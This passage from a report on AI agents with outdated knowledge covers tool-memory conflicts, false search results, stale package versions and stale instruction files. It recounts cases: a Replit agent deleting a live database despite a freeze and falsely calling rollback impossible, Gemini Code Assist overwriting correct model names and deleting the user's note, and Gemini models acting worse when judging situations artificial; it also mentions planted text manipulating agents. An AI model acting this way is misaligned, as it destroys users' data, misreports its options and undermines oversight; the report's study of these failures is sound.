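Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, built a test called TicToc from cases like this. It has 76 scenarios, from stock prices to archived records, and each conversation comes in three versions with a short, medium or long gap before the last question. At least five people judged whether the agent should call a tool again or answer from what it already had. The researchers kept the 3,016 cases on which people clearly agreed and scored 18 models as follows:

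score = ½ × (share of "call the tool" cases where the model called it + share of "just answer" cases where it did not)

Without timestamps, models had no way to tell how much time had passed, and the best one scored just over 55 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. With a timestamp on every message, no model exceeded 65 percent. Most models called tools more often, even when people thought it unnecessary. They also called tools more in longer conversations, possibly because they relied on the number of messages rather than the timestamps.

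The written reasoning of the Qwen3 models helps explain this. The models had timestamps available, but fewer than 4 percent of their reasoning texts contained one, even though models do reasonably well when asked directly to reason about dates.

A general reminder to be aware of elapsed time had little or no effect. Detailed rules with examples helped o3 and o4-mini a lot, but helped most other models little. Training on part of the test data produced large gains on the remaining scenarios, though only in open models with at most 8 billion parameters. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and the standard was what people preferred, not whether the old information had changed.

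## When a live source contradicts memory, which does the model believe?

When an agent checks a live source, the result may differ from the model's parametric knowledge, which is what it learned in training. This is a tool-memory conflict, and the agent has to decide which to use. Its memory may be out of date, but a search can also return an old page or a page about something else.

In several experiments, models dropped correct answers when a tool returned a wrong one. Gemini 3, however, treated 2024 as the current year and rejected genuine news articles as a result. These findings seem contradictory, but they are easier to reconcile when we consider what each experiment measured.

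### Four cases

Memory and tool can each be right or wrong, which gives four cases.

| | The tool is right | The tool is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Memory is right | The two agree, so there is no conflict | The model should keep its own answer |
| Memory is wrong | The model should follow the tool | The model should accept neither answer |

A model that always follows its tools is wrong whenever they are, even if its memory is right. Always trusting memory causes the opposite error and prevents the model from ever learning that anything has changed. Memory and tools can each be right or wrong, which gives four cases, and either rule fails in two of them, including the one where both sources are wrong. To do better, a model needs some idea of which source is more likely to be right about the particular question.

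### How far one page should change a belief

Suppose official documentation describes a feature that an agent does not remember. As an illustration, assume that such a page appears with probability 0.95 if the makers have added the feature and 0.02 if they have not, since documentation is occasionally wrong. Let p be the chance that the agent gave to the addition before it read the page. Bayes' rule then gives:

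chance that the feature was added = 0.95p ÷ (0.95p + 0.02(1 − p))

| What the agent assumes | Chance before reading (p) | Chance after reading |
|---|---|---|
| 18 months have passed since training | 42 percent | 97 percent |
| No time has passed since training | 1 percent | 32 percent |

The 42 percent figure is the earlier estimate for a detail of an actively developed library. Both agents apply the rule correctly to the same page, but only the agent that allows for the passage of time accepts the page.

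A second, equally strong page would raise the doubtful agent's confidence from 32 to about 96 percent if the two pages were independent. If the agent suspects that one person forged both, as Gemini 3 suspected of Karpathy's articles, the second page raises its confidence very little.

A model's memory can also contain both the old fact and the new one. In *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026), four open models sometimes gave an outdated answer even though the newer fact was recoverable from their weights. Starting the prompt with a date brought out the newer fact in 61 to 81 percent of these cases. In such cases, a live source only has to lead the model to use the newer of two facts it has already learned.

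### Conflicts on exam questions

Cheng, Pan and Amiri (2025), in *Investigating Tool-Memory Conflicts in Tool-Augmented LLMs*, named this problem "tool-memory conflict". They asked seven models each question twice, once told to use only memory and once told to use only tools, and counted a conflict whenever the answers differed. The questions came from standard tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge. The last three columns below show which source was right, as shares of the conflicts, calculated from the published counts.

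| Model | Questions with a conflict | Only the tool right | Only memory right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.1 percent | 51 percent | 19 percent | 30 percent |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 15.3 percent | 41 percent | 22 percent | 38 percent |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 15.5 percent | 59 percent | 19 percent | 22 percent |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 26.9 percent | 31 percent | 43 percent | 26 percent |
| Watt 8B | 48.6 percent | 10 percent | 39 percent | 51 percent |
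| QwQ 32B | 75.4 percent | 7 percent | 44 percent | 48 percent |
| Groq-LLaMA-3 8B | 83.2 percent | 1 percent | 46 percent | 53 percent |

The seven conflict rates average 39.9 percent, although the paper's text gives 49.8 percent. GPT-4o would do better if it always followed its tools, and Qwen2.5 72B if it always followed its memory. The tools themselves probably did not cause the smaller models' poor results, since even a perfect calculator returns a wrong answer when the sum is entered incorrectly.

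Cheng and colleagues also report how often each model picked the wrong source when only one was right, but these figures probably measure something else, so they are poor evidence about which source a model favors. GPT-4o is reported to have chosen the tool over a correct memory in 41.7 percent of cases and its memory over a correct tool in 41.9 percent, which would be little better than chance. But for six of the seven models, the two figures add up exactly to the share of questions on which tool and memory agreed, which two separate error rates would hardly do by chance.

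None of the remedies in the paper worked well. A warning to watch for misinformation lowered the conflict rate by at most 4.3 points. Retrieving additional information did better, lowering it by 1.9 to 19.7 points. But a lower conflict rate doesn't necessarily mean more correct answers, because a model could eliminate every conflict by repeating whatever the tool returned. The study also has little to do with stale knowledge, since the answers to mathematics exam questions don't change.

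### A test in which the right answer is known

To measure whether a model chooses well, an experiment has to control which source is right. In *MemToC*, Varlamov, Zinnatullin and colleagues (2026) did this using 542 short factual questions with verified answers. They first asked a model for its best guess without tools. Then they asked again, supplying each of four tool results: the right answer, a plausible wrong answer of the same type (such as another person or year), an error message, or nothing. With three wordings of the instructions, this made 6,504 test episodes.

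The study tested five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The pooled results leave out the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, which was not trained to follow instructions, because too few questions qualified under two of the wordings.

| Model | Kept its correct answer when the tool was wrong | Followed a correct tool when its own answer was wrong | Repeated the tool's answer when both were wrong |
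|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.1 percent | 93.1 percent | 78.6 percent |
| Gemma 2 9B | 9.2 percent | 86.3 percent | 79.4 percent |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 6.5 percent | 91.8 percent | 86.0 percent |
| Mistral 7B | 10.9 percent | 86.0 percent | 78.4 percent |

A program that always copied the tool's answer would score 0, 100 and 100 percent, and these models come close to that. The rates in the first column may even be too favorable, since the models had to guess where they might otherwise have said they didn't know. The differences between models mean less than they appear to, because Qwen2.5 7B kept the most correct answers under one wording and the fewest under another.

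Larger size helped only a little. In a single run, a compressed version of Llama 3.3 70B kept 21 percent of its correct answers and followed correct tools 96 percent of the time. It also became much less likely to decline to answer after a tool error.

### Can training improve the choice?

Varlamov and colleagues then tried to teach the models to choose better. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues a model's training on examples of the desired answer. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains it on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. The researchers trained each model on half the questions and tested it on the other half. They counted a method as a success if the model kept more of its correct answers and did not become noticeably less likely to follow correct tools. The table gives the changes in percentage points.

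| Model | Method | Correct answers kept | Correct tools followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | SFT | +14.3 | No significant change |
| Llama 3.1 8B | DPO | +5.8 | No significant change |
| Gemma 2 9B | SFT | +17.0 | +5.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B | DPO | +9.3 | No significant change |
| Qwen2.5 7B | SFT | No improvement | +5.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | DPO | No significant change | No significant change |
| Mistral 7B | SFT | +41.8 | −27.6 |
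| Mistral 7B | DPO | +6.0 | −4.5 |

Both methods worked on Llama and Gemma but failed on Qwen and Mistral. SFT made Qwen more likely to accept tool results in general, including wrong ones. Mistral became less likely to accept tool results at all.

Mistral's large gain shows the trade-off between openness to updates and resistance to false sources. Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on how often the tool is right. Leave aside the conflicts in which both sources are wrong, and let t be the share of the rest in which the tool is right. SFT then changes Mistral's accuracy by this many points:

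41.8 × (1 − t) − 27.6 × t

Training Mistral to resist its tool helps overall only if the tool is right in fewer than about 60 percent of conflicts. Official documentation for a fast-changing library might be right in nine of ten conflicts with an old model's memory. At that rate, Mistral would lose about 21 points from the training. Llama gained 14.3 points with no measurable loss, but its gain would shrink to about 1.4 because it would seldom need to resist a tool that reliable.

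Prompt instructions that help a model keep its correct answers can also make it follow correct tools less often. Warning Llama that the tool might be unreliable made it keep its correct answers 13 percentage points more often and follow correct tools 7 points less often, a net gain only if the tool is right in less than about 65 percent of conflicts. Asking the model to judge which source was more likely to be right raised the first rate by 32 points and lowered the second by 9, a net gain if the tool is right in up to about 78 percent of conflicts. An instruction to abstain and report the disagreement cut the rate of following correct tools from 88 to 24 percent.

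In 19 of the 20 combinations of model and method that the researchers tested, the model also became less willing to decline when a tool failed or a question had no answer. The skill carried over only partly to other material. After training on a separate set of questions, Gemma kept 4.6 points more of its correct answers in the original test, while Llama showed no significant gain.

### Frontier models and false search results

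More capable models are not always better at judging when to trust a tool. In *When the Tool Decides*, Wang and Vemuri (2026) gave small Qwen2.5 models a tool that predicts a research paper's subject from a network of citations. The tool was right for only 30 to 71 percent of papers, depending on how closely a paper's subject matched those of its neighbors in the network. The model with 7 billion parameters gave the tool's answer 97.6 to 99.2 percent of the time, compared with about 60 percent for the model with 1.5 billion. The tool could report when its prediction looked doubtful, but in 83 percent of cases the larger model made a single call without requesting this report.

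Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) tested newer and larger models in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*. They let models search the web for answers to 418 factual questions and rewrote the search results to contain a false answer. Across 14 models, how often a false answer reached the final reply depended heavily on how believable it was.

| Kind of false answer | Example for "Who is the German chancellor?" | Average adoption |
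|---|---|---|
| Once true, or easily confused with the truth | Olaf Scholz, a former chancellor | 68.0 percent |
| Invented or implausible | "Teslan Fengrave" | 36.9 percent |
| Unrelated | "11" | 12.6 percent |

Outdated answers are among the most persuasive, so an agent with current knowledge can return to an old belief after reading an old page.

For four frontier models, Yang and colleagues used 90 of the questions and only the believable kind of false answer.

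| Model | Adopted the false answer | Did so after answering correctly without search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 52.0 percent | 36.5 percent |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59.3 percent | 33.3 percent |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.2 percent | 40.0 percent |
| Grok 4.6 | 48.9 percent | 34.9 percent |

The samples are small, so although Claude Sonnet 5's measured rate was 33.3 percent, its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 14 to 55 percent. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models, which may do better.

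Adopting the false answer was sometimes reasonable. Each question had one fixed false answer, so a second search tended to confirm it, and a model with old information should usually defer to search results that agree. This reasoning does not apply to facts that cannot change, yet on those facts the models gave up more than half of the answers they had got right without searching. For example, all 14 models in the main test correctly named Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, but after a search several named Albert II, a monkey.

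### Why other tests find stubborn models

Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, traces much of the disagreement between studies to how they present the conflict. In one earlier experiment, researchers swapped one name for another in existing passages and left details that no longer fitted, and models kept their remembered answer about 47 percent of the time. In another, models followed the contradicting text about 96 percent of the time when it was written fluently around the false claim.

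Jeripity Venkata then put the same false claims to five models in different ways. The table shows how often two of the models followed the claims.

| Situation | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| The model sees only the false claim and the question | 99.1 percent | 98.4 percent |
| The model has already given its own answer | 85.1 percent | 84.0 percent |
| The prompt tells it to use its own knowledge and warns that the document may contain errors | 7.6 percent | 6.1 percent |

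A model is less likely to accept a contradicting source once it has stated its own answer, particularly on a well-known subject. After giving its own answer, Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed it for 95 percent of the most obscure subjects but 72 percent of the most popular ones. Gemini 3 had also given its answer about the current year before Karpathy showed it his evidence. That may have made it less likely to change its answer, though nobody tested this.

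How plausible a claim seems can affect whether a model follows instructions about which source to use. Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025), in *Task Matters*, told GPT-5.2 to answer from its own knowledge and ignore an accompanying passage. It gave its own answer 89.2 percent of the time when the passage agreed with it, 33.7 percent when the passage plausibly contradicted it, and 71.8 percent when the contradiction was implausible. When the model was told to use only the passage, its score fell by about 31 points if the passage was implausible. GPT-5.2 therefore relied too much on plausible passages it was told to ignore and too little on implausible ones it was told to use. An article from late 2025 would seem implausible to a model that assumes the year is 2024.

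Where the information appears to come from matters less consistently. Yang and colleagues gave six models the same false search results in three forms. The models adopted them 75.4 percent of the time as tool output, 77.4 percent as information from the user and 82.7 percent as retrieved background text. For arithmetic, false results misled the models 40.2 percent of the time when they came from a code runner, but only 1.8 percent when the user supplied them. Varlamov and colleagues found that Qwen2.5 7B repeated wrong answers 35 percentage points less often when they arrived as a retrieved passage instead of a tool result. Three of their five models showed no such difference.

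In *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?*, Bronder (2026) tested a newer model, Claude Opus 5, on made-up items with color codes. The model accepted a false code in 57 of 60 trials when it came in a tool result, and in all 60 when it came in ordinary text that the user had announced in advance. In an earlier version of the test, it accepted 14 of 24 false codes from a tool result and none from its own previous remark. The model had no memory of these items, so the test measures whether it accepts unsupported claims, not whether it gives up knowledge. Still, the results don't support the idea that models always trust tools more than users.

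Models can say how reputable a source is, but reputation seems to matter more when two live sources disagree than when a live source contradicts memory. In *Whose Facts Win?* (2026), models shown two contradictory statements preferred governments to newspapers, and newspapers to individuals and social media. But when Yang and colleagues labelled false search results with a source, models adopted the false claims 72.2 percent of the time for Reuters and 72.0 percent for Reddit.

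Researchers have also disagreed about whether models resist updates most on facts that change. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that they do, using the DynamicQA dataset. A second dataset, MULAN, gave the opposite result. *Temporal Conflicts in LLMs* (Dey, Ounis and colleagues, 2026) applied each study's method to the other's data. MULAN's result held under both methods, while DynamicQA gave mixed results. DynamicQA labels facts as changeable if people often edit the matching Wikipedia articles, so even a film's director can count as a changeable fact. The better evidence therefore suggests that models update changeable facts more readily, as they should, though it comes from models with at most 12 billion parameters.

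Whether a model applies new information correctly also depends on the task. It can answer a question by copying one name from the text in front of it, but to write code it has to apply the new information at every relevant call. At any of those calls it can return to a familiar pattern, even if it treats the update as correct. That is probably part of the reason many programs in the experiments by Ashik and colleagues used a documented update but did not run.

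### Reasons for suspicion

An agent that accepted every live source would be easy to mislead, because some pages were never right and others are out of date. In *Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026), agents whose tools kept returning misleading results did worse than agents that got no results. Errors also build up over several steps. Yang and colleagues gave six models tasks that required both looking up a fact and calculating with it. The models averaged over 98 percent with correct tools, but between 20 and 26 percent when both tools returned false results.

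An agent's own notes can also mislead it. Bronder describes an agent that guesses which plan a customer has and saves the guess as a note. Days later, another session retrieves the note, which has a record number and a time and so looks like the result of a lookup. A label may not be enough to prevent this mistake. When Bronder marked such records as unchecked, Claude Opus 5 accepted 15 of 24 false codes, compared with 14 without the label. It also accepted far fewer correct codes with the label.

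People may also plant text where agents are likely to read it, to spread a false claim or influence what an agent does. An agent should treat a page as evidence about the world, not as instructions. Checking each statement is not a complete defense. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026) describes how selected true statements can lead agents to a false conclusion.

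In the Bayesian example, an agent that distrusts a page should raise the 0.02 figure, which is the chance that the page would appear even if the makers had not added the feature. For an unsigned page on an unknown site, 0.3 might be more realistic. The agent that started at 42 percent would then end at about 70 percent, which is high enough to justify another check but too low to rely on. If the agent instead assumes that nothing has changed, it will reject good sources along with bad ones.

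### What a good agent does

A good agent first dates both claims. Suppose it remembers Friedrich Merz as German chancellor and finds an article that names Olaf Scholz. If the article is from 2024, the two don't conflict, because Merz succeeded Scholz in May 2025. The agent then considers whether a change could explain the disagreement. A function in a software library may have gained an argument since training, but the first animal to orbit the Earth can't have changed.

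If doubt remains, the agent should look for evidence that does not depend on the source in question. Yang and colleagues told six models to verify conflicting results with further tool calls. Adoption of false search results fell only from 75.4 to 70.0 percent, probably because further searches tended to return the same false answer. The instruction did not reduce accuracy when the results were correct. Telling the models to compare the results with what they knew lowered adoption further, to 67.6 percent, but accuracy with correct results fell from 94.2 to 90.9 percent.

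An independent check can do far better. In a separate run, Bronder gave Claude Opus 5 a tool for verifying the codes. The model used it in all 144 conversations and gave the right answer every time. This is close to the best case, because the prompt invited the model to check and the tool was always right. For programming tasks, running the call in the installed version is often a check of this quality.

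The agent should also tell the user about the disagreement, which models rarely do on their own, even when they notice it. Yang and colleagues found a warning in 4.2 percent of the replies that passed on false results from searches or code, and one model, Muse Glimmer, wrote most of those warnings. Two Qwen3 models questioned the search result in their written reasoning in 50 and 59 percent of the cases where they went on to adopt it, but almost never told the user. In *MemToC*, none of the 120 replies that repeated a wrong tool result acknowledged the conflict.

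Two annotators, both members of the MemToC team, judged what an assistant should do in 100 such conflicts. They generally preferred a reply that pointed out the disagreement to one that silently followed one source. When both sources were wrong, they preferred a plain statement of uncertainty to an unexplained refusal.

An agent can report such a conflict briefly. It might write that the documentation for the installed version requires a second argument, that it remembered only one, and that it followed the documentation. If the conflict affects the result and the agent can't resolve it, the user should decide. *AgentAbstain* (2026) describes a similar case, in which the instructions required a verification tool that was missing. Claude Opus 4.7 told the user which tool was missing and offered three ways to proceed.

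## What goes wrong when the agent notices nothing?

An agent can compare its memory with a live source only if something prompts it to check. Some errors from outdated knowledge prompt a check and others don't. The table lists them from easiest to hardest to notice.

| Failure | What the agent sees | Example | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A loud error | An error message | Code that calls the removed scipy.histogram | The message itself |
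| A working result built on an old method | Success | Code that calls a deprecated function | A comparison with current documentation |
| A false belief that nothing contradicts | Nothing, because it never acts | "This database can't be restored" | An attempt to restore it |

An agent can often fix the errors it notices before the user hears about them, so the mistakes left in finished work are mostly ones it didn't notice. These mistakes aren't always harmful, since old methods can work well for years.

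### Why success hides the problem

Software makers often keep an old name working after they introduce a new one, so that existing programs don't break. Programmers call this a compatibility layer. The tianpan.co blog post *Your Model Thinks Your Stack Is Two Years Old* (2026) gives the example of pandas, a Python library for working with tables, which kept its DataFrame.append function for years after introducing a replacement. An agent that remembered append still got the right table, so it had no reason to look anything up. Code that used append broke later, when pandas removed the function.

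A harness can also hide errors in tool calls. Claude Code's client, for example, drops fields it doesn't recognize, and the call succeeds anyway. Tests seldom reveal that code uses an outdated method, because most of them check only the program's output, and old and new methods often produce the same output.

Human review may not help either. A post on tianpan.co argues that reviewers look for unfamiliar code, so they can miss outdated code, which is the most familiar kind. Someone who learned the web library React in 2022 may see nothing odd in a pattern that a later version broke. The post doesn't measure how often this happens, but its explanation is plausible.

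All these safeguards respond to something the agent has done. If an agent decides that a feature doesn't exist, it never calls the feature, so there is no error to read and nothing to test.

### Old names put back in place of new ones

Google warns in its developer documentation that coding agents often suggest deprecated Gemini models, older software libraries and outdated code because of their training cutoff. Google gives no figures, and it uses the warning to introduce a set of tools that it offers as a remedy. Users have reported the same problem, though. In a post on Replit's forum, *Why is Replit by default implementing depreciated LLM versions*, one user complained of having to look up the latest model names for the agent, which still tried to connect to GPT-3.5.

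People often complain about agents' outdated knowledge of GitHub Actions, a service that runs automated jobs on a software project. Each job uses ready-made steps called actions, and whoever writes the job puts a version number after each one. In *simonw/actions-latest*, Willison (2025) was fed up with Claude Code writing version 4 of an action that sets up Python when version 6 was current.

In these cases the agent chose an old version for new code. It is worse when an agent finds a correct new name and replaces it with an old one. In *Gemini 2.5 flash 04-17 is too sticky on Gemini Code Assistant*, Luiz_Gabriel_dos_San described Google's coding assistant doing this repeatedly. The project used Gemini 2.5 Flash, which Google had just released as a stable version, and a preview of the smaller Flash-Lite. The assistant replaced both with a Flash preview from April. The user had explained in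 a project file that the April model was out of date, and the assistant deleted the explanation.

The user blamed the assistant's built-in guidelines, which supposedly listed only the April model as fast and efficient. If that is right, the outdated belief came from text in the context rather than from training. A forum reply said that the April name had pointed to the newer Flash model since June 19, 2025, so the program would have run without an error. The substitution was still harmful because the assistant had also removed Flash-Lite, a different model.

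AI code reviewers can make the same mistake about other people's work. In mid-2025, Cursor's BugBot flagged the model name claude-sonnet-4-20250514 as invalid because "Claude 4" supposedly did not exist, according to the forum post *FALSE BUG*. The name was valid, and the user guessed that BugBot ran on an older model and hadn't been given the date. In March 2026, *fix(code-reviewer): require tool verification before asserting facts about external systems* (Jamie-BitFlight, 2026) reported that an AI reviewer had asserted version numbers for GitHub Actions from its training data, and that correct versions were downgraded as a result.

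On March 15, 2026, justin808 (2026) proposed one such downgrade to the open-source project Shakapacker in *Fix claude-code-review checkout action version*. The one-line change replaced version 6 of actions/checkout, the action that copies a project's code onto the machine running the job, with version 4. The explanation given was "v6 does not exist". Version 6 did exist, and a record on GitHub (2025) shows an update bot moving another project to it in November 2025.

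All three AI reviewers of the change repeated the false claim. Greptile gave the change its top confidence score, and Claude called it a "straightforward, correct fix". The claim was in the description they were reviewing, so their agreement is weak evidence that each believed it independently. The only test justin808 listed checked the file's formatting. Four automatic checks also passed, but version 4 would work whether or not version 6 existed. The change went into the project the next day.

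The origin of the false claim is unclear. The branch name contains "codex", which suggests that OpenAI's coding agent wrote the change, but a person may have supplied the reason for it.

Version 4 still works, so tests would still pass, but the project lost a security precaution. According to zizmor, a security checker for these jobs, versions of actions/checkout before 6 store a login credential inside the copied project, while newer versions keep it in a separate temporary folder. With an older version, a later step that publishes the project folder could publish the credential too.

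### Package versions: old, invented and vulnerable

Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus (2026), in *YUL*, measured how often current agents choose old package versions. They wrote 60 programming tasks, each suited to a popular package that the task didn't name, and ran each task three times. A run counted as stale if the version the agent declared ruled out the latest release. Among the runs in which the agent used the package, 42 of 146 were stale for Claude Opus 5.5 (29 percent) and 54 of 139 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (39 percent).

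GitHub Actions accounts for most of the outdated choices. Both agents chose outdated versions in all 30 of their runs there, such as version 4 of actions/checkout when 7.0.1 was the latest. Without those runs, the rates fall to 10 percent for Opus and 22 percent for DeepSeek.

The difference comes mainly from the tools. For Python and JavaScript packages, the agents mostly used install commands that fetch the latest release, and no run used an outdated version. GitHub Actions has no such command, so the agents typed a version number from memory. More recent training might not fix this. Claude Opus 5 has reliable knowledge to the end of May 2026, so the newer Opus 5.5 has probably seen version 6 of actions/checkout, but it may still write version 4 because years of published examples use it.

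Looking up the version usually helped. For Java packages, Opus checked the public registry in 24 of 30 runs and chose an outdated version in 6, while DeepSeek checked in 14 and chose an outdated version in 19. But DeepSeek twice consulted an index that was out of date. In another run, its lookup returned 26.7.0 as the latest release of a database package, but it chose 9.7.0 "for predictability".

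Some of the old versions were deliberate choices to keep packages compatible, so the rates overstate how often the agents went wrong. Sharma and colleagues treat any old version as a security risk, citing research that found security issues four times as likely in systems with outdated packages. Part of that difference may be because teams that neglect updates also neglect other things.

An old version installs normally, but if the agent tries to install a version it invented, the package manager can't find it and immediately returns an error. The best-known figures on invented versions come from Sonatype's *From Guesswork to Grounded*, which advertises one of the company's products for supplying AI agents with package data. Sonatype asked GPT-5 to recommend upgrades for 36,870 components used in business software, without access to a live registry. In 27.76 percent of cases, the model named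 a version that did not exist.

GPT-5 also stated how confident it was in each recommendation:

| Stated confidence | Recommendations | Share naming a version that did not exist |
|---|---|---|
| High | 1,359 | 1.7 percent |
| Medium | 23,463 | 19.2 percent |
| Low | 12,048 | 47.4 percent |

In Sonatype's data, only 23 of the 10,235 invented versions came with high confidence, and more than half came with low confidence. These figures are evidence against Sonatype's conclusion that AI makes dangerous mistakes "with high confidence". A harness that looked up every low-confidence answer would have caught most of the invented versions.

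These inventions aren't stale knowledge, since no such version was ever current. The model's ignorance of recent releases probably encouraged it to guess, however.

Real versions with security problems are harder to notice because they install without an error. GPT-5's advice made 345 components less secure, about 1 percent of the total. It recommended a release of the package `color` that attackers had altered to steal cryptocurrency. Sonatype's account implies that the attackers published this release after the model's training cutoff. If so, the model must have generated the next version number without any record of it in its training data, and the number happened to match a real release.

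In March 2026, Sonatype extended the study to newer models (Williams, 2026, *Sonatype finds live data beats larger AI models on upgrades*). Sonatype's *Making AI Software Development Safe at Machine Scale* found that the best of them invented a version in about one case in 16, down from about one in four. Over the same period, the share of answers advising no change rose from about 17 to 33 percent. One reason the models gave was that the installed version was too recent for them to tell whether a newer one existed.

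Advice to change nothing never causes an error, and it was usually safe, since 93 to 95 percent of it concerned components with no known vulnerability. But the models had partly replaced visible failures with ones that are easy to miss. The most cautious models left 800 to 900 serious vulnerabilities in place, and according to Sonatype, most of these had a safe upgrade.

Agents working on real projects seem to cause less trouble than the headline figure suggests, partly because they seldom choose new packages. Twist and Zhang (2025), in *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, found that only 1.3 percent of 26,760 changes proposed by agents added a new package. Singla, Çakar and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making*, studied 117,062 package changes by agents and people, and found that agents chose a version with an already known vulnerability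 in 2.46 percent of cases. They point out that an evaluation based on passing tests would miss this problem.

### A rollback that the agent called impossible

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was testing the coding agent of Replit, a platform for building applications. The agent deleted the project's live database despite a freeze on changes. The database held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback would not work. Fortune reported that this was wrong and that Lemkin recovered the data manually.

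The Stack quoted Replit's quick-start guide, which said that a rollback returns an application to an earlier checkpoint and also undoes "any database changes". Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said that the company had backups and that one click would restore a whole project.

Nobody has established why the agent made the false claim. Lemkin thought it had either made up the answer or didn't know what recovery options it had. The underlying models, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, may have had no record of the feature from training, and the agent's context may not have described it.

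The agent may instead have assumed that Replit kept the live database separate from the development environment, as many companies do. The guide describes rollback as affecting the "development environment", so the agent could have concluded that a rollback wouldn't restore the deleted data. Replit began to separate the two automatically only after the incident. Choosing between these explanations would require the agent's full context, and The Stack noted that Lemkin had not posted the complete prompts.

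Whatever its origin, the claim that a rollback was impossible could easily have gone unchallenged. An agent that believes this has no reason to attempt a rollback, and neither does a user who believes the agent. If Lemkin had accepted the answer, he would have given up data he could still recover. He told Fortune that he now knew to challenge such statements.

### When a model takes the present for fiction

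A false belief about the date can distort how an agent interprets both search results and requests. Gemini 3 Pro took genuine search results from 2026 for satire. When the user asked for the most surprising events of the year so far, the model reasoned that the user might want predictions, or that 2026 might be a fictional setting. Its final answers were still mostly reasonable.

The simplest explanation is again that the model assumed the current date was close to its training cutoff. Training may also have contributed. Models practice on many artificial tasks, so a model may learn to suspect a test whenever something looks odd. One user speculated that the cause was training against prompt injection, in which someone plants text to mislead a model, because that training could make a model suspicious of any strange claim. More than one of these explanations could be true, and we can't tell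 which from the published conversations. A model's written reasoning also doesn't always show what caused its answer.

The mistake matters because people and models act differently when they think nothing is at stake. An agent may see no point in checking the facts in a news report it takes for fiction, and it may be less careful about deleting a company's records if it thinks they are part of a simulation.

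Some evidence supports the second worry. Researchers who tested Gemini models found that the models sometimes took undesired actions even after reasoning that the situation was contrived. In some cases that reasoning made the actions more likely. The models typically treated the situation as a puzzle to solve by unconventional means or as a simulation without consequences. A model could also behave better because it suspects a test, which would make the results too favorable.

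The models in those experiments correctly judged that the situations were artificial. A deployed agent could mistake a real system for an artificial one because the date looks wrong. This is an inference from two separate findings, since the experiments did not use the date to make the models suspicious.

### How an outdated belief outlives the session

A mistake in a conversation normally ends with the conversation. But if the agent writes it into a project file, other agents and later sessions load it as context. A newer model trained on the current fact can then use the outdated one because it appears in an instruction an older model wrote.

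An agent can write its mistake into a project's documentation. Gemini Code Assist changed the model names in the user's project and rewrote the file that explained them, so the next session would have found an explanation that matched the mistake. Many projects also let an agent write the first version of their instruction file. *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* (2026) uses the term "Init Fossilization" for cases where nobody reviews or updates that file afterward, which often leaves in place instructions that no longer apply.

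Code and records can also pass on a mistaken belief. The false statement about actions/checkout is now part of Shakapacker's history, where a later agent may read it. Greptile also saw it as a point in the change's favor that all 15 uses of the action in the project would now be version 4. Old code can therefore be treated as a reason to keep old code, much as models completing a line tend to copy a deprecated function from surrounding lines.

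Even a correction can go out of date. In the Replit forum discussion about GPT-3.5, one suggested workaround was a standing instruction to use GPT-4o and not to change the model. That solved the immediate problem, but once GPT-4o was outdated, the instruction would keep an agent from choosing a newer model.

*When Instruction Files Go Stale* (Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues, 2026) tested what agents do with outdated instructions, using three real ones from open-source projects. Each had been correct until someone moved the code it referred to. The researchers planted small bugs and asked two models to fix them across 732 runs, with the instruction left outdated, corrected or removed.

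In the project pyflow, the AGENTS.md file gave a command for running tests in a folder that had since moved. Agents followed the outdated path in 78 of 80 runs. The failure often looked like a success because the agents sent the test output through the command tail, which shows only the last lines. The system then reported that tail had succeeded, although no test had run. In 19 of Claude Sonnet 5.5's 40 runs with the outdated command, its first check of the bug fix tested nothing.

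The agents recovered within a few steps and fixed the bug in nearly every run. Sonnet made about two more tool calls per run than with the correct command, an increase of a third. The researchers detected no extra work from the other two instructions. Agents followed an outdated procedure for adding a component in about two-thirds of runs, but never went to an outdated code location, because their tasks didn't require it.

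Agents have more trouble when the project doesn't produce an error. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (Mehtiyev et al., 2026) tested Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex on 40 purpose-built Python projects whose instruction files called for a different coding style from the one in the code. The agents followed the file in 90.1 percent of the choices scored. Either style would run, so the agents had no sign of which one was out of date.

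Both experiments started with an outdated instruction already in place. Neither followed a belief from a model's memory into a file and then to another agent, so the evidence covers these steps only separately. The customer-plan example described earlier comes closest to showing the full sequence, with an agent saving a guess and a later session mistaking it for the result of a lookup.

Outdated instructions seem to be common. Mehtiyev and colleagues cite a survey of 356 projects, 23 percent of which had instruction files flagged for possibly outdated references to code. Agents are well placed to correct these instructions because they run into the problem first. But in the 732 runs, no agent repaired the instruction that had misled it, so the next session would have started with the same wrong command. Even agents that noticed other outdated parts of the file did not fix that instruction.

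## What keeps an agent's knowledge current?

Agents rarely correct the outdated text that misleads them, so someone else has to keep their knowledge current. A deployer or platform maker can add current facts to the context the model reads as it works. Whoever controls the model's weights can instead change the facts stored in them.

Most practical remedies put current information in the model's context, because text is easy to edit and works with any model. Research on changing the weights has mostly used small open models, and the changes often damage knowledge they weren't meant to affect.

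### Facts in the system prompt

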